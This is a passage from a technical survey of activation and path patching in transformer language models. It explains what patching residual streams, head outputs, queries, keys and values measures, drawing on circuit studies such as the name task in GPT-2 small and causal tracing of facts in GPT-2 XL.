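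2. Start a third run, on the clean prompt. Overwrite the sender's output with its corrupted value, and hold every other head at its clean value.
3. Let the MLPs and the normalisation steps recompute from the altered stream.
4. Store the value that each receiver takes in this run.
5. Run the model on the clean prompt once more, overwrite only the receivers with the stored values, and let everything after them recompute. Compare the logit difference with that of the clean run.

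Step 2 blocks every route to the receiver that passes through another head. It also stops the receiver from affecting anything, since a head with a frozen output does not respond to a new query. The run in step 5 lets the receiver respond. When the receiver is the final residual stream, the third run already gives the result, so the run in step 5 is unnecessary.

On the name task, Wang and colleagues first used the final residual stream as the receiver and tried each head at the final position as the sender, averaging over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Corrupting heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 is head 6 of layer 9) lowered the logit difference, so in the ordinary run these heads push the model towards "Mary". Corrupting heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so these heads push the model away from "Mary".

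This result gives the size and sign of each head's contribution but doesn't explain how the head produces it, so Wang and colleagues also examined attention and weights. The three helpful heads gave the recipient's name an average attention weight of 0.59, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit. They then calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For the three helpful heads, that name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the output, the same was true 98% of the time for the two opposing heads, compared with 12% for an average head, so these heads also copy names, but with a negative sign.

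Plain patches to these heads, such as those in Munigety's experiment, also measure any effects that pass through later heads. Wang and colleagues note that the later name-copying heads depend on the output of the earlier ones. A plain patch to head 9.9 can therefore also change what heads 10.0 and 10.7 write. To trace the circuit further back, they repeated path patching, using as receivers the queries, keys and values of the heads they had already found.

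Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method from one sender to any set of paths, so that experimenters can test a whole explanation at once. They list the paths the explanation relies on, compute those from the original input, and compute all the others from a different input. If the explanation is complete, the output should not change.

They tried this on induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, in a two-layer model without MLPs. According to the standard explanation, a first-layer head labels each token with the token before it, and a second-layer head uses the label to find the token that followed the current one earlier in the sequence. This explanation accounted for 28.2% of the two induction heads' effect on the model's loss, where 0% means it does no better than scrambling every path through those heads. Adding routes through first-layer heads that attend to the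 current token raised the figure to 48.6%. The standard explanation included real parts of the mechanism, but more than half of the effect came from routes that neither version included.

### What the experimenter holds fixed

Researchers use the terms "direct effect" and "path patching" for several procedures that hold different parts of the model fixed.

| Procedure | Later heads | Later MLPs | What it measures |
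|---|---|---|---|
| Plain activation patch | Recomputed | Recomputed | Total effect |
| Logit attribution, as in Lieberum and colleagues | Held | Held | Direct contribution to the logits |
| Path patching to the final stream, as in Wang and colleagues | Held | Recomputed | Direct effect plus routes through MLPs |
| Head scoring, as in Tan and colleagues | Held | Recomputed | Direct effect plus routes through MLPs |
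| Path patching without freezing, as in Nguyen and colleagues | Recomputed | Recomputed | Whatever reaches the output through a chosen receiver |

Lieberum and colleagues also describe a stricter way to patch a single connection. To change only what component B receives directly from component A, they subtract A's target output from B's input and add A's source output. They don't recompute the MLPs between A and B, so the result excludes the routes through those MLPs, which Wang and colleagues' version includes.

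Tan and colleagues wanted to replace most of the attention heads in Qwen3-1.7B with a more efficient kind, so they needed to know which of the 448 heads the model relies on to retrieve a detail from a long text. They overwrote one head's output at a time with its output from a prompt containing a different detail, and held all later attention outputs at their clean values. They argue that later heads could otherwise compensate for the change and hide the patched head's importance. They let the MLP outputs change so that the score would include how the rest of the network uses the head's output.

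A head that affects the answer only by changing a later MLP's input can therefore score highly here, even though its direct effect, strictly defined, is zero. Only 29 heads changed the result by at least 1% of the gap between the two prompts, and 407 changed it by less than 0.5%.

The score excludes some routes by design, so it needs to be checked against the unrestricted model. Tan and colleagues corrupted the highest-scoring heads together and let the model generate its answer. Corrupting only the first few reduced retrieval accuracy from near-perfect to a small fraction, while corrupting the same number of random heads had little effect at first.

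At the other extreme, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, hold nothing else fixed when they corrupt a sender in a clean run. They store the changed output of one receiver and patch only that output into a second clean run. If head A affects head B and head B affects head C, this method finds a link from A to C even if C never reads A's output directly. Wang and colleagues' version would not find this link unless an MLP also carried the signal.

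In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, Nguyen and colleagues report a strong link from head 2 of layer 10 to head 23 of layer 14, but heads and MLPs in between could have relayed the effect. Their paper says readers should treat such links as causal dependencies, not as confirmed direct connections. A dependency may be enough for deciding which heads to remove together, but explaining how information moves through the model requires the narrower measurement.

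### Direct and total effects in Chinchilla

The choice matters less in practice when direct and total effects agree closely. Lieberum and colleagues compared the two in Chinchilla, an 80-layer model DeepMind trained in 2022, using multiple-choice questions from six subjects. They calculated how much each head and MLP at the final position directly added to the logit of the correct letter, relative to the average over A, B, C and D. Of the 5,200 components, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effect.

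They then patched each of the 45 components in the ordinary way, with activations from a second prompt that had a different correct letter. The total effects matched the direct effects "only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues had no firm explanation, but suggested that later layers may weaken logits that are too strong, or that mixing activations from two prompts may have side effects.

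This shortfall is larger than it looks, because the two measures use different baselines. The direct effect is the component's whole contribution to the correct letter, while the patch measures a change from one prompt to another. If a component adds $d$ to the correct letter relative to the average of the four, it adds an average of $-d/3$ to each wrong one. If later components do not respond, patching it from a prompt with a different answer should then change the source answer's relative logit by $d + d/3$, a third more than the direct effect. Patching the top two components produced changes well below $d$, so something later in the model must have offset much of their contribution, unless the fixed normalisation scale distorted the comparison.

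Head 18 of layer 24 showed the opposite pattern, with one of the smaller direct effects among the 45 but a very large total effect, almost all of it mediated. The head moves information from the text of the correct answer to the final token, where later heads use it to find the matching letter. A search based on direct effects alone could easily have missed it. Lieberum and colleagues measured total effects only for components that ranked highly by direct effect, so other heads like it may lie outside the 45.

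Tan and colleagues avoid this problem in their newer model by first finding the heads that write to the output, then using path patching to find earlier heads that feed into them. They then repeat the search from those earlier heads. Each head's score is the larger of its two effects. For retrieval from long texts, they found no new contributions after about two rounds.

### Mediation and amplification

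A component with a large total effect may carry information that would not otherwise reach the output, which is mediation in the usual sense, or it may amplify a signal that is already on its way there. A plain patch can give the same result in both cases.

Suppose a model's logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. In one version of the model, an early head adds 1 and a late head adds 3, and the two heads independently get their information from the names in the sentence. In the other version, the early head still adds 1, but the late head reads the early head's output from the residual stream and adds 3 more in the same direction.

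| What the experimenter patches (denoising) | Recovery if the heads work separately | Recovery if the late head amplifies |
|---|---|---|
| Late head | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Early head, everything later recomputed | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Early head, late head held fixed | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Patching the late head gives 0.75 in both versions, and so does noising it. The experimenter can tell the versions apart only by patching the early head twice, once with the late head free to change and once with it held fixed. In the second version, the late head has no information of its own and only multiplies the early head's effect by four.

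A component can also amplify a signal by multiplying it, for example when a head makes a later head attend more strongly to a token. Denoising such a head alone may have no effect, because the corrupted run contains no signal for it to amplify.

Published circuits contain possible amplifiers, but researchers have rarely tested whether these components amplify anything. Wang and colleagues found three heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, that affect the name task through the keys of later heads. They hypothesize that these heads amplify other heads' signal about the repeated name's position.

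The unfrozen procedure of Nguyen and colleagues is especially likely to mix the two. As they point out, the score for a link cannot exceed the receiver's influence on the output, so pairs with strong receivers tend to score higher. A sender that contributes a small signal to a strong receiver can rank above one that contributes a large signal to a weak receiver.

### Tracing facts in GPT-2 XL

In the best-known use of component patching, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find which parts of a model mediate its recall of a fact. Their paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They used 1,000 prompts for which the model knew the right continuation, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which continues with "Seattle". To corrupt a prompt, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens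 ("The Space Needle"), which lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. They then restored clean values at one site at a time, a form of denoising that they call causal tracing. Their "indirect effect" is what this report calls the total effect of the patch.

They produced one map for residual vectors, one for MLP outputs and one for attention outputs. The table gives peaks from each map, with recovery calculated from probabilities rather than logits.

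| Values restored | Position and layer | Gain in probability | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One residual vector | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 points | 0.47 |
| Ten successive MLP outputs | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 points | 0.35 |
| Ten successive attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 points | 0.09 |
| Ten successive attention outputs | Final token, around layer 32 | 8.0 points | 0.43 |

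The residual map shows an early site at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, and a late site at the final token near the end of the network. The late site is unsurprising, but the early one was the new finding. The other two maps suggest that MLPs matter most at the early site and attention at the late one.

However, the maps differ in granularity. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer had a negligible effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten layers at a time. A recovery of 0.35 is therefore the effect of restoring a block of ten MLPs, not just the one at its centre. *But is it really in Rome?*, a forum post that re-examined the method, also points out that restoring ten layers cannot identify one layer that contains the fact.

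The averages also hide differences between facts. When Meng and colleagues chose the best block of MLPs for each prompt, patching it raised the probability of the right answer to 23.6% on average, compared with 15.0% for the best fixed site. Part of this difference comes from picking the highest of many values, but the important site does vary. For "Windows Media Player", it was the first word of the name, not the last.

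### Severing the MLP path

These maps don't show whether the clean vector at the early site already contains what the later layers need or requires further processing by the MLPs at that token. To find out, Meng and colleagues restored a residual vector at a subject token as before, but froze all the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. The clean vector could still affect the answer through attention, but not through the MLPs at that token.

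With the MLPs frozen, restoring the vector in the lowest layers lost its effect. In higher layers, freezing the MLPs made little difference. When Meng and colleagues froze the attention outputs at the subject token instead, they saw no such contrast between lower and higher layers. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers are essential for processing the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the final token.

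The lowest layers are the most informative part of this test. If the MLPs only amplified a signal already on its way to the output, some of the effect there should have survived without them. The effect disappeared, which suggests that the MLPs mediate it. But freezing an MLP at its corrupted value does more than remove its contribution, because the MLP still writes what it computed from the noisy subject, and that output may interfere with the clean vector.

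The difference also fades in higher layers, but this is weaker evidence because some of the fading is unavoidable. The higher the restored vector, the fewer MLPs remain for it to affect, and after the last layer there are none. Beyond this, the experiment shows the depth at which the difference disappears and the lack of a similar difference for attention.

The plain map and the frozen-path test can also disagree. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer (2022)* repeated both tests on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The plain map showed a strong effect for attention in the earliest layers at the last subject token, unlike in GPT-2 XL. Yet the frozen-path test suggested that attention was not an important mediator of factual recall there. The paper attributes this difference to early attention assembling the tokens of the subject's name. Restoring the attention outputs supplies the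 assembled name, while a residual vector restored after that step already contains it and no longer needs those heads.

### What later work made of the claims about facts

Meng and colleagues concluded more broadly from their maps that the middle MLPs store facts. To test this, they changed the weights of a single MLP to make the model associate, for example, the Space Needle with Paris. On a standard benchmark, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Many researchers took up both parts of the work. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way? (2025)* describes causal tracing as a central framework for interpretability and knowledge editing. *MLPs are Hebbians (2026)* cites the editing and probing studies as strong evidence that MLPs are a main place where models store facts.

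The general pattern has also appeared in newer kinds of model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models (2026)* traced facts in four models, including LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked tokens and can attend in both directions. All four had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention. Removing the MLPs' contribution confirmed the early site. Attention in the early layers also had an effect, though a smaller one, in Qwen and in Dream, which was initialised from Qwen.

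The pattern is less clear in models that take speech as input. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models (2026)*, the MLPs in the middle layers of the language model again had larger effects than other MLPs, and attention had smaller effects across many layers. But the first word of the subject mattered more than the last, and the paper concludes that the audio encoder and the language model both contribute to recalling a fact.

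The evidence for the claim about particular layers is weaker. *KnowledgeDebugger (2026)*, a tool for tracing and editing facts, cites a 2023 finding that the best layer for editing a fact is largely unrelated to the layer that causal tracing identifies. Its own tests show that the traced layer also changes with the wording of the prompt. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, tracing identified layer 16 when the prompt said that the tower "is in the middle of" the city, layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording.

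Tracing and editing can point to different layers because they test different things. Patching an activation shows that the answer depends on a component's output in a particular run, while an edit shows that new weights can produce a different answer. A successful edit needs only a layer whose output still reaches the components that read it, even if the original fact came from elsewhere. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at one layer is not evidence that the model stored the original fact there.

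## What does patching queries, keys or values separately measure?

Patching a head's output shows how much the head matters, but not why its output differed between the two runs. The head may have attended to different tokens, or it may have attended to the same tokens and copied something different from them. Patching queries, keys and values separately can distinguish these cases.

A query or a key can affect a head's output only by changing the attention pattern. The head then averages the target run's own values with new weights. A value patch leaves the weights alone and changes the vectors that the head averages. If $A$ and $v$ are the target run's pattern and values, and $A'$ and $v'$ are the source run's, the difference between the two runs' weighted values at position $i$ splits exactly into three sums:

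$$r'_i - r_i = \sum_j (A'_{ij} - A_{ij})\,v_j \;+\; \sum_j A_{ij}\,(v'_j - v_j) \;+\; \sum_j (A'_{ij} - A_{ij})(v'_j - v_j)$$

Patching the pattern alone produces the first sum and is equivalent to patching the query at position $i$ together with the keys at every position $i$ can attend to. Patching the values alone produces the second sum. The third sum is an interaction that appears only when the pattern and the values change together.

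A value patch at a token the head ignores therefore does nothing, even if the source run attends strongly to that token. A key patch can also change how much the head attends to other tokens. The attention weights for each query position sum to 1, so a new key that lowers the score of "John" raises the weight on "Mary", although nothing at "Mary" has changed.

### A worked example

Suppose a head chooses between two tokens. The first has score $qk$ and value $v$, and the second always has score 0 and value 0. With single numbers in place of vectors, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid, and the head's output is

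$$\text{output} = \text{sigmoid}(qk)\cdot v$$

In the clean run, $q = k = 2$ and $v = 1$, so the output is sigmoid(4) = 0.982. In the corrupted run, all three are 0, so the output is 0.

| Patched | Output after denoising | Recovery | Output after noising | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q$ | 0 | 0% | 0.500 | 49% |
| $k$ | 0 | 0% | 0.500 | 49% |
| $v$ | 0.500 | 51% | 0 | 100% |
| $q$ and $k$ | 0 | 0% | 0.500 | 49% |
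| $k$ and $v$ | 0.500 | 51% | 0 | 100% |
| All three | 0.982 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

The three separate shares sum to 51% for denoising and 198% for noising because the clean output has two parts. The clean value alone produces 0.5, since a head with a score of 0 still puts half its attention on the first token. The other 0.482 requires the clean query, key and value together. Denoising only one of them never produces this second part, so no denoising share includes it, while all three noising shares do because noising any one of them removes it.

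An experimenter who only denoised would conclude that this head's queries and keys don't matter. One who only noised might conclude that the query and the key each account for half of the output, although corrupting both costs no more than corrupting one. (In the corrupted run the output's slope with respect to $q$ and $k$ is also zero, one of the problems that gradient approximations have at these sites.)

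The shares also depend on the corrupted prompt. If it changes only $q$, from 2 to 0, then denoising $q$ recovers 100% and denoising $v$ recovers nothing, because $v$ is the same in both prompts. Zero recovery from patching values therefore doesn't show that the head makes no use of them.

### The whole vector or one component's contribution

"Patching a head's query" can refer to two interventions. The simpler one replaces the entire query vector. The head computes its query from the residual stream, so this is equivalent to patching the residual stream only as input to that query. Like any residual patch, it doesn't show which earlier component wrote the important information.

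The other intervention replaces what one earlier component contributes to the query. If the scale of the normalisation stays fixed, and leaving out constant terms, the query is a sum:

$$q_i \approx \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\sum_c W_Q\, o_{c,i}$$

Here $o_{c,i}$ is what component $c$ added to the stream at position $i$, and $\sigma_i$ is the normalisation divisor. For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, replacing the whole query changes all 118 terms of this sum, while path patching from one earlier head changes that head's term and, through it, the terms of the MLPs between the two heads.

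Replacing a whole query can have a smaller or larger effect than replacing one sender's contribution to it. If two senders push the query in opposite directions, replacing either contribution may have a large effect, while replacing the whole query has almost none. If many senders supply the same information, replacing the whole query can break the behaviour even when replacing any single contribution does not.

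Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) may have found a case of the second kind in their study of compressed models, *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*. They rounded a model's activations to four bits, which damaged its ability to retrieve items from the prompt. In Qwen3-4B, they then restored an upstream head's output in just the value input of one receiving head, or in just that head's query and key inputs. Restoring a single connection never improved retrieval, and in several cases made it worse, even though the damage flowed through only a few dozen heads.

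### Tracing the name task backwards

Patching contributions separately lets researchers trace a circuit from the output back towards the prompt. Wang and colleagues did this for the name task. They started from the three "name mover" heads, which copy "Mary" to the output, and looked for earlier heads that affect them.

They patched only the name movers' queries. They didn't patch the values because they had already found that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. They also thought the keys at "Mary" probably hold little information about the task, because the name comes so early in the sentence. Both reasons are plausible, but they didn't test either one by patching.

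Four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, had a large effect through the name movers' queries at the final token. When Wang and colleagues corrupted all four contributions at once, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". They called these heads S-inhibition heads because, in the ordinary run, the heads keep the name movers' attention away from the subject of the sentence, "John".

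The S-inhibition heads attend mainly from the final token to the second "John". Wang and colleagues repeated the search with these heads as receivers, and then again with some of the heads they found in that search.

| Receiver | Through its queries | Through its keys | Through its values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 | Not studied | Not studied |
| S-inhibition heads | No significant effect | Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 | Duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0; induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 |
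| Induction heads | No significant effect | Previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 | Not studied |

The table gives the order of the computation when read from the bottom up. The previous-token heads act at "went", the word after the first "John", and record there that the preceding word was "John". The induction heads use that record to attend from the second "John" to "went". The duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" directly to the first. Both the induction heads and the duplicate-token heads write information about the position of the first "John". The S-inhibition heads copy this information to the final token, where it enters the name movers' queries and lowers their attention score for the first "John".

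The same piece of information is therefore part of a value at one head and part of a query at the next. Patching whole head outputs could have found most of these heads, but it would not have shown that the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend rather than what they copy.

The sign of an effect can also depend on which vector receives it. The two duplicate-token heads help the model through the S-inhibition heads' values but appear to hurt it through the same heads' keys. An ordinary patch to a duplicate-token head combines both effects.

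Wang and colleagues checked what the S-inhibition heads pass on by patching their outputs from sentences with altered names or word order. If $P$ is 1 when the patched outputs indicate the original position of the first "John" and −1 when they indicate that of "Mary", and $T$ is 1, 0 or −1 when they carry the name "John", an unrelated name or "Mary", the resulting logit difference is roughly

$$LD \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

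with a mean error of 7% of the unpatched score. The position matters more than twice as much as the name. Most of this position signal seems to come from the heads one step earlier. Patching the duplicate-token and induction heads from sentences with an altered position lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching them from sentences with another name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads' output encodes the position.

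### When the values carry the difference

For another task in the same model, the values matter far more than the attention pattern. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) tests GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number above 32 is a sensible continuation. The model's score is the total probability of valid end years minus the total probability of the others. This difference averaged 81.7%.

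Seven attention heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, where the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 raise the probability of later years. Hanna and colleagues corrupted the prompts by replacing the start year's last two digits with "01". They expected the heads to attend to the start year whatever it was, so they thought they could ignore queries and keys.

This was only roughly true. Patching the heads' queries and keys from the "01" prompts reduced the circuit's performance by 15%, while patching their values left it unable to do the task. The 15% drop arises because the heads attend less to the start year when it is "01" than when it is most other years. A different corrupted year could well have given a different drop, since this attention varies irregularly from year to year.

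Hanna and colleagues then traced the values back to the first four MLPs and three heads in layer 0, all acting at the start year. Similar components contributed to the keys, but different ones contributed to the queries, and they set those aside. In a test that left the queries uncorrupted, the extended circuit kept 98.3% of the smaller circuit's performance. The test therefore supports their account of which year the heads copy, but not their account of how the heads find that year.

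### Telling two training histories apart

In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) patched queries, keys and values and found a difference between two groups of models that could both solve the same task. They trained small two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last token of a string. The model had to infer which token to copy from four solved examples in each prompt. Some models saw the two rules equally often throughout training, while others started with 90% copy-last examples and moved gradually to an even mix.

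The researchers made the corrupted prompts by relabelling the four examples according to the other rule and leaving the final string unchanged. They then restored clean values in the second layer and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned. The table shows the average recovery, in per cent, for only those models that had learned both rules.

| Restored in layer 2 | Uneven start: copy first | Uneven start: copy last | Even mix: copy first | Even mix: copy last |
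|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Keys | 81.2 | 39.0 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
| Values | 19.7 | 19.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Keys and values | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MLP input | 54.9 | 89.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In the models trained on an even mix, the keys account for almost all of the effect. Both rules, copying the first token and copying the last, work by directing the second layer's attention to the right token, and the MLP plays no part. In the models with an uneven start, copying the first token depends mostly on the keys, while copying the last depends mostly on what the MLP reads.

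The zeros for queries don't show that the layer could work without them. Restoring queries and keys together gave exactly the same accuracies as restoring the keys alone. This suggests that the query at the answer position was effectively the same in both runs, so the patch had nothing to restore.

For the copy-last rule after an uneven start, patching keys alone recovers 39% and patching values alone recovers 19%, but patching both recovers 100%, much like the worked example. The head's multiplication may not explain all of the 42-point gap between the joint result and the sum of the separate ones, because accuracy counts an answer only once it overtakes the alternatives. Two patches that each move the logits halfway can therefore both score zero. The key result also varied widely between models, with a standard deviation of 34 points, so the average of 39% may describe few of them.

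The MLP row also overlaps with the others because the clean MLP input includes the clean output of layer 2's attention. Restoring that input therefore can't show whether the rule came from that attention or from layer 1. To find out, Bruijns and colleagues replaced the attention output with its average. In the models with an uneven start, accuracy on copy-last stayed at 99.1%, while accuracy on copy-first fell to 2.1%. Layer 2's attention can restore the copy-last rule, but the model normally doesn't need it because layer 1 has already supplied the MLP with the answer.

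This difference mattered when the researchers trained the models to refuse one of the two tasks. The models with the shared, key-based route temporarily began to refuse the other task as well. This effect was much weaker in the models with separate routes.

### Matching labels in queries and keys

Queries and keys affect attention only through their product. In the worked example, $q = k = -2$ gives the same output as $q = k = 2$, because the product is 4 in both cases. Copying only the query from one run into the other makes the product −4 and cuts the output from 0.982 to 0.018. Copying the key as well restores the output to 0.982. Patching the query alone can therefore have a large effect even when the head behaves identically in both runs.

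Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used this property to test how models track changing facts. In the prompts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The items in R and S are then swapped, and the model must output what Box R contains. It could either rewrite its record of every box at the swap, or keep the original record and redirect the lookup from Box R to Box S only once it reaches the question.

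Oh and Demberg first traced the circuit by path patching separately into a receiver's values and its queries. In Gemma 2 9B, the resulting chain alternates between the two, as it does in the name task. Information about the swap reaches one group of heads through their queries, passes to a second group through their values, and then enters the queries of the heads that retrieve the answer. The final circuit contained 38 of the model's 672 heads and chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size.

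They then copied only attention patterns, from a prompt that listed different objects and named the boxes in a different order. The second group's patterns carried information about which position to attend to, but almost none about the object there. Patching them raised the logit of "rabbit" by 6.79. "Rabbit" was the object in the original prompt at the position of the other prompt's answer. When the other prompt changed only the objects and kept the boxes in their original order, the logit of its answer rose by only 0.26.

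If such a head finds its place by matching labels, shifting the label in either the query or the keys should redirect it, and shifting both should cancel out. To test this, Oh and Demberg averaged queries and keys over many prompts for each place in the list, then added the difference between two averages to a running model. In the table, "Attention" is the change in the log ratio of attention to the new place to attention to the old one, and "Logits" is the corresponding change in the answer's logits.

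| What they shifted | Gemma 2 9B: attention | Gemma 2 9B: logits | Llama 3.1 8B: attention | Llama 3.1 8B: logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random direction | −0.28 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 1.02 |
| Query | 2.66 | 4.25 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Keys | 2.08 | 3.51 | 1.20 | 2.92 |
| Query and keys | −0.12 | 1.57 | 0.98 | 1.05 |

The Gemma 2 9B results fit the matching account well. The query shift multiplied the attention ratio by about 14 on average, and the combined shift returned it almost to its original value. Gemma 3 12B showed the same pattern, but the query shift's effect on attention was a tenth as large.

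In Llama 3.1 8B, only the keys mattered. Shifting the query had no more effect than shifting it in a random direction, and adding the query shift to the key shift cancelled little of the change in attention. Oh and Demberg conclude that Llama models carry the label mainly in their keys. The averaging may instead have missed the label in Llama's queries, since it assumes that each label corresponds to a fixed direction. The path patching doesn't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't include keys as receivers.

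Redirecting attention may not be enough to change the answer. In Gemma 2 9B, shifting only the keys of the box names moved attention nearly as much as shifting all the keys (1.92), but changed the logits by only 0.04. Shifting only the keys of the objects changed the logits by 4.35. The box-name keys presumably had little effect on the logits because the values at those positions carry little information about the objects inside the boxes.

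### What is lost when attention patterns stay fixed

Some methods keep all the original attention patterns while tracing an effect through the model. This makes attention linear, because each head then only sums its values with fixed weights. It also removes every effect that passes through a query or a key. In the name task, the S-inhibition heads would lose their main effect, which is on the name movers' attention.

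Anthropic's attribution graphs, which map how a model's internal features affect one another on a single prompt, originally had this limitation. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that tends to stand for something recognisable, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, give an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The original graph correctly showed a strong link from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it didn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" instead of some other word.

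Their solution uses the fact that an attention score, before the softmax, is a product of two sums. If each residual vector is a weighted sum of features $f$, then

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} \alpha_a\,\beta_b\; f_a^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K f_b \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

where $\alpha_a$ is the strength of feature $a$ at the query's position and $\beta_b$ is the strength of feature $b$ at the key's. Each term says how much one pair of features adds to the score. For "Sally", the important heads combined a general search for names with a specific search for names of aunts and uncles.

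Kamath and colleagues changed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" only where the chosen heads compute their keys. This patches one contribution, with a feature as the sender. When they suppressed the feature, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic aunt names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, possibly because later heads compensated by attending where they had not before. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, fewer than half as many heads were enough. Freezing patterns can therefore make a small set of heads look more decisive than it is when the patterns are free to change.

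A question about bananas shows more clearly what an analysis with fixed attention patterns can miss. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The graph traced both answers back to broadly similar features at the word "banana", and the differences between them didn't explain the opposite answers. The answers differed because different heads carried the information. One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the colour is right for a banana, another set does so when it is wrong, and the two sets transform the information they copy in different ways.

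When Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" with "red" in only these heads' queries, attention moved from the first set to the second and the answer changed to "No". Patching the value at "banana" could not have revealed this, because the colour acts through the query.

The method explains attention scores but not attention patterns, because a token's attention weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. The researchers still had to search by hand for features that lower competing tokens' scores. In some cases, the error terms, which contain what the features fail to capture, obscured part of the mechanism.

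### Keys and values that several heads share

Sharing keys and values between heads saves memory, and models differ in how much they share. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* reports that Gemma 2 2B has eight query heads and four sets of keys and values per layer, while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B each have 32 query heads and eight sets.

In Llama 3.1 8B, four query heads share each key, so replacing a key changes the scores of all four and the result can't be attributed to any one head. An experimenter can instead compute one head's scores with the source key and leave the other three heads with the target key. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* defines its key patches this way. TransformerLens makes this possible by giving each query head its own copy of the shared matrices.

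Both definitions are valid, but they measure different things. The single-head patch isolates one head's role, but it creates a state that the model can't reach by itself, in which heads that share a key receive different versions of it. The group patch keeps the key shared, as it is in the model, but it can hide the fact that two heads use the same key for opposite purposes. The four single-head effects also may not add up to the group's effect.

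Shared key and value matrices also complicate experiments on weights. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copies parts of a fine-tuned model's weights into the base model to find where training stored a new ability. For each attention head, it copies only the query and output matrices, because a shared key or value matrix can't be credited to one head. This keeps the comparison between heads fair, but the head scores leave out any part of the ability that fine-tuning stored in the key and value matrices.

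### Before or after normalisation and position encoding

Many models change queries and keys after computing them. Rotary position encoding rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position in the text. If $R_i$ is the rotation at position $i$, the score before scaling becomes

$$(R_i q_i)\cdot(R_j k_j) = q_i \cdot R_{j-i}\,k_j$$

so it depends on the content of the two vectors and on the distance between them. Values undergo no rotation.

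When the source and target positions are the same, patching a whole query or key before the rotation is equivalent to patching it afterwards, because both runs apply the same rotation. The results can differ when the positions differ, for example when an experimenter copies a key from position 5 of one prompt to position 9 of another. Patching before the rotation copies only the key's content, which the model then encodes as belonging to position 9. If the experimenter patches after the rotation, the key still matches queries as if it were at position 5.

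Qwen3 models also normalise each head's queries and keys before rotating them. Patching before or after this step again gives the same result if the patch replaces the whole vector at the same position. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* replaces queries after both steps, but patching before them would have given the same result at matching positions.

Whether a patch is applied before or after normalisation matters more when it replaces only part of a vector. For example, normalisation scales the query (3, 4) to length 1, giving (0.6, 0.8). If the source query's first coordinate is 0, copying that coordinate before normalisation gives (0, 4), which is then scaled to (0, 1). Copying it after normalisation gives (0, 0.8). The earlier patch therefore raises the normalised second coordinate from 0.8 to 1, even though it copies only the first.

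The same issue affects patches to one component's contribution. Wang and colleagues recompute the layer's normalisation, so changing one head's contribution slightly rescales all the others. Kamath and colleagues replace the normalisation with a linear approximation, which keeps the contributions separate but loses some accuracy.

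## What do the sites show when all are tried on one task?

Most experiments patch only one or two kinds of site. When two experiments disagree, the cause may be the site, the model, the task or the measure. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* patches the residual stream, component outputs, queries, keys and values in one model, on one task, with one scoring rule, so differences in its results are easier to attribute to the site. The model is Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, whose language part has 36 layers with 32 heads each.

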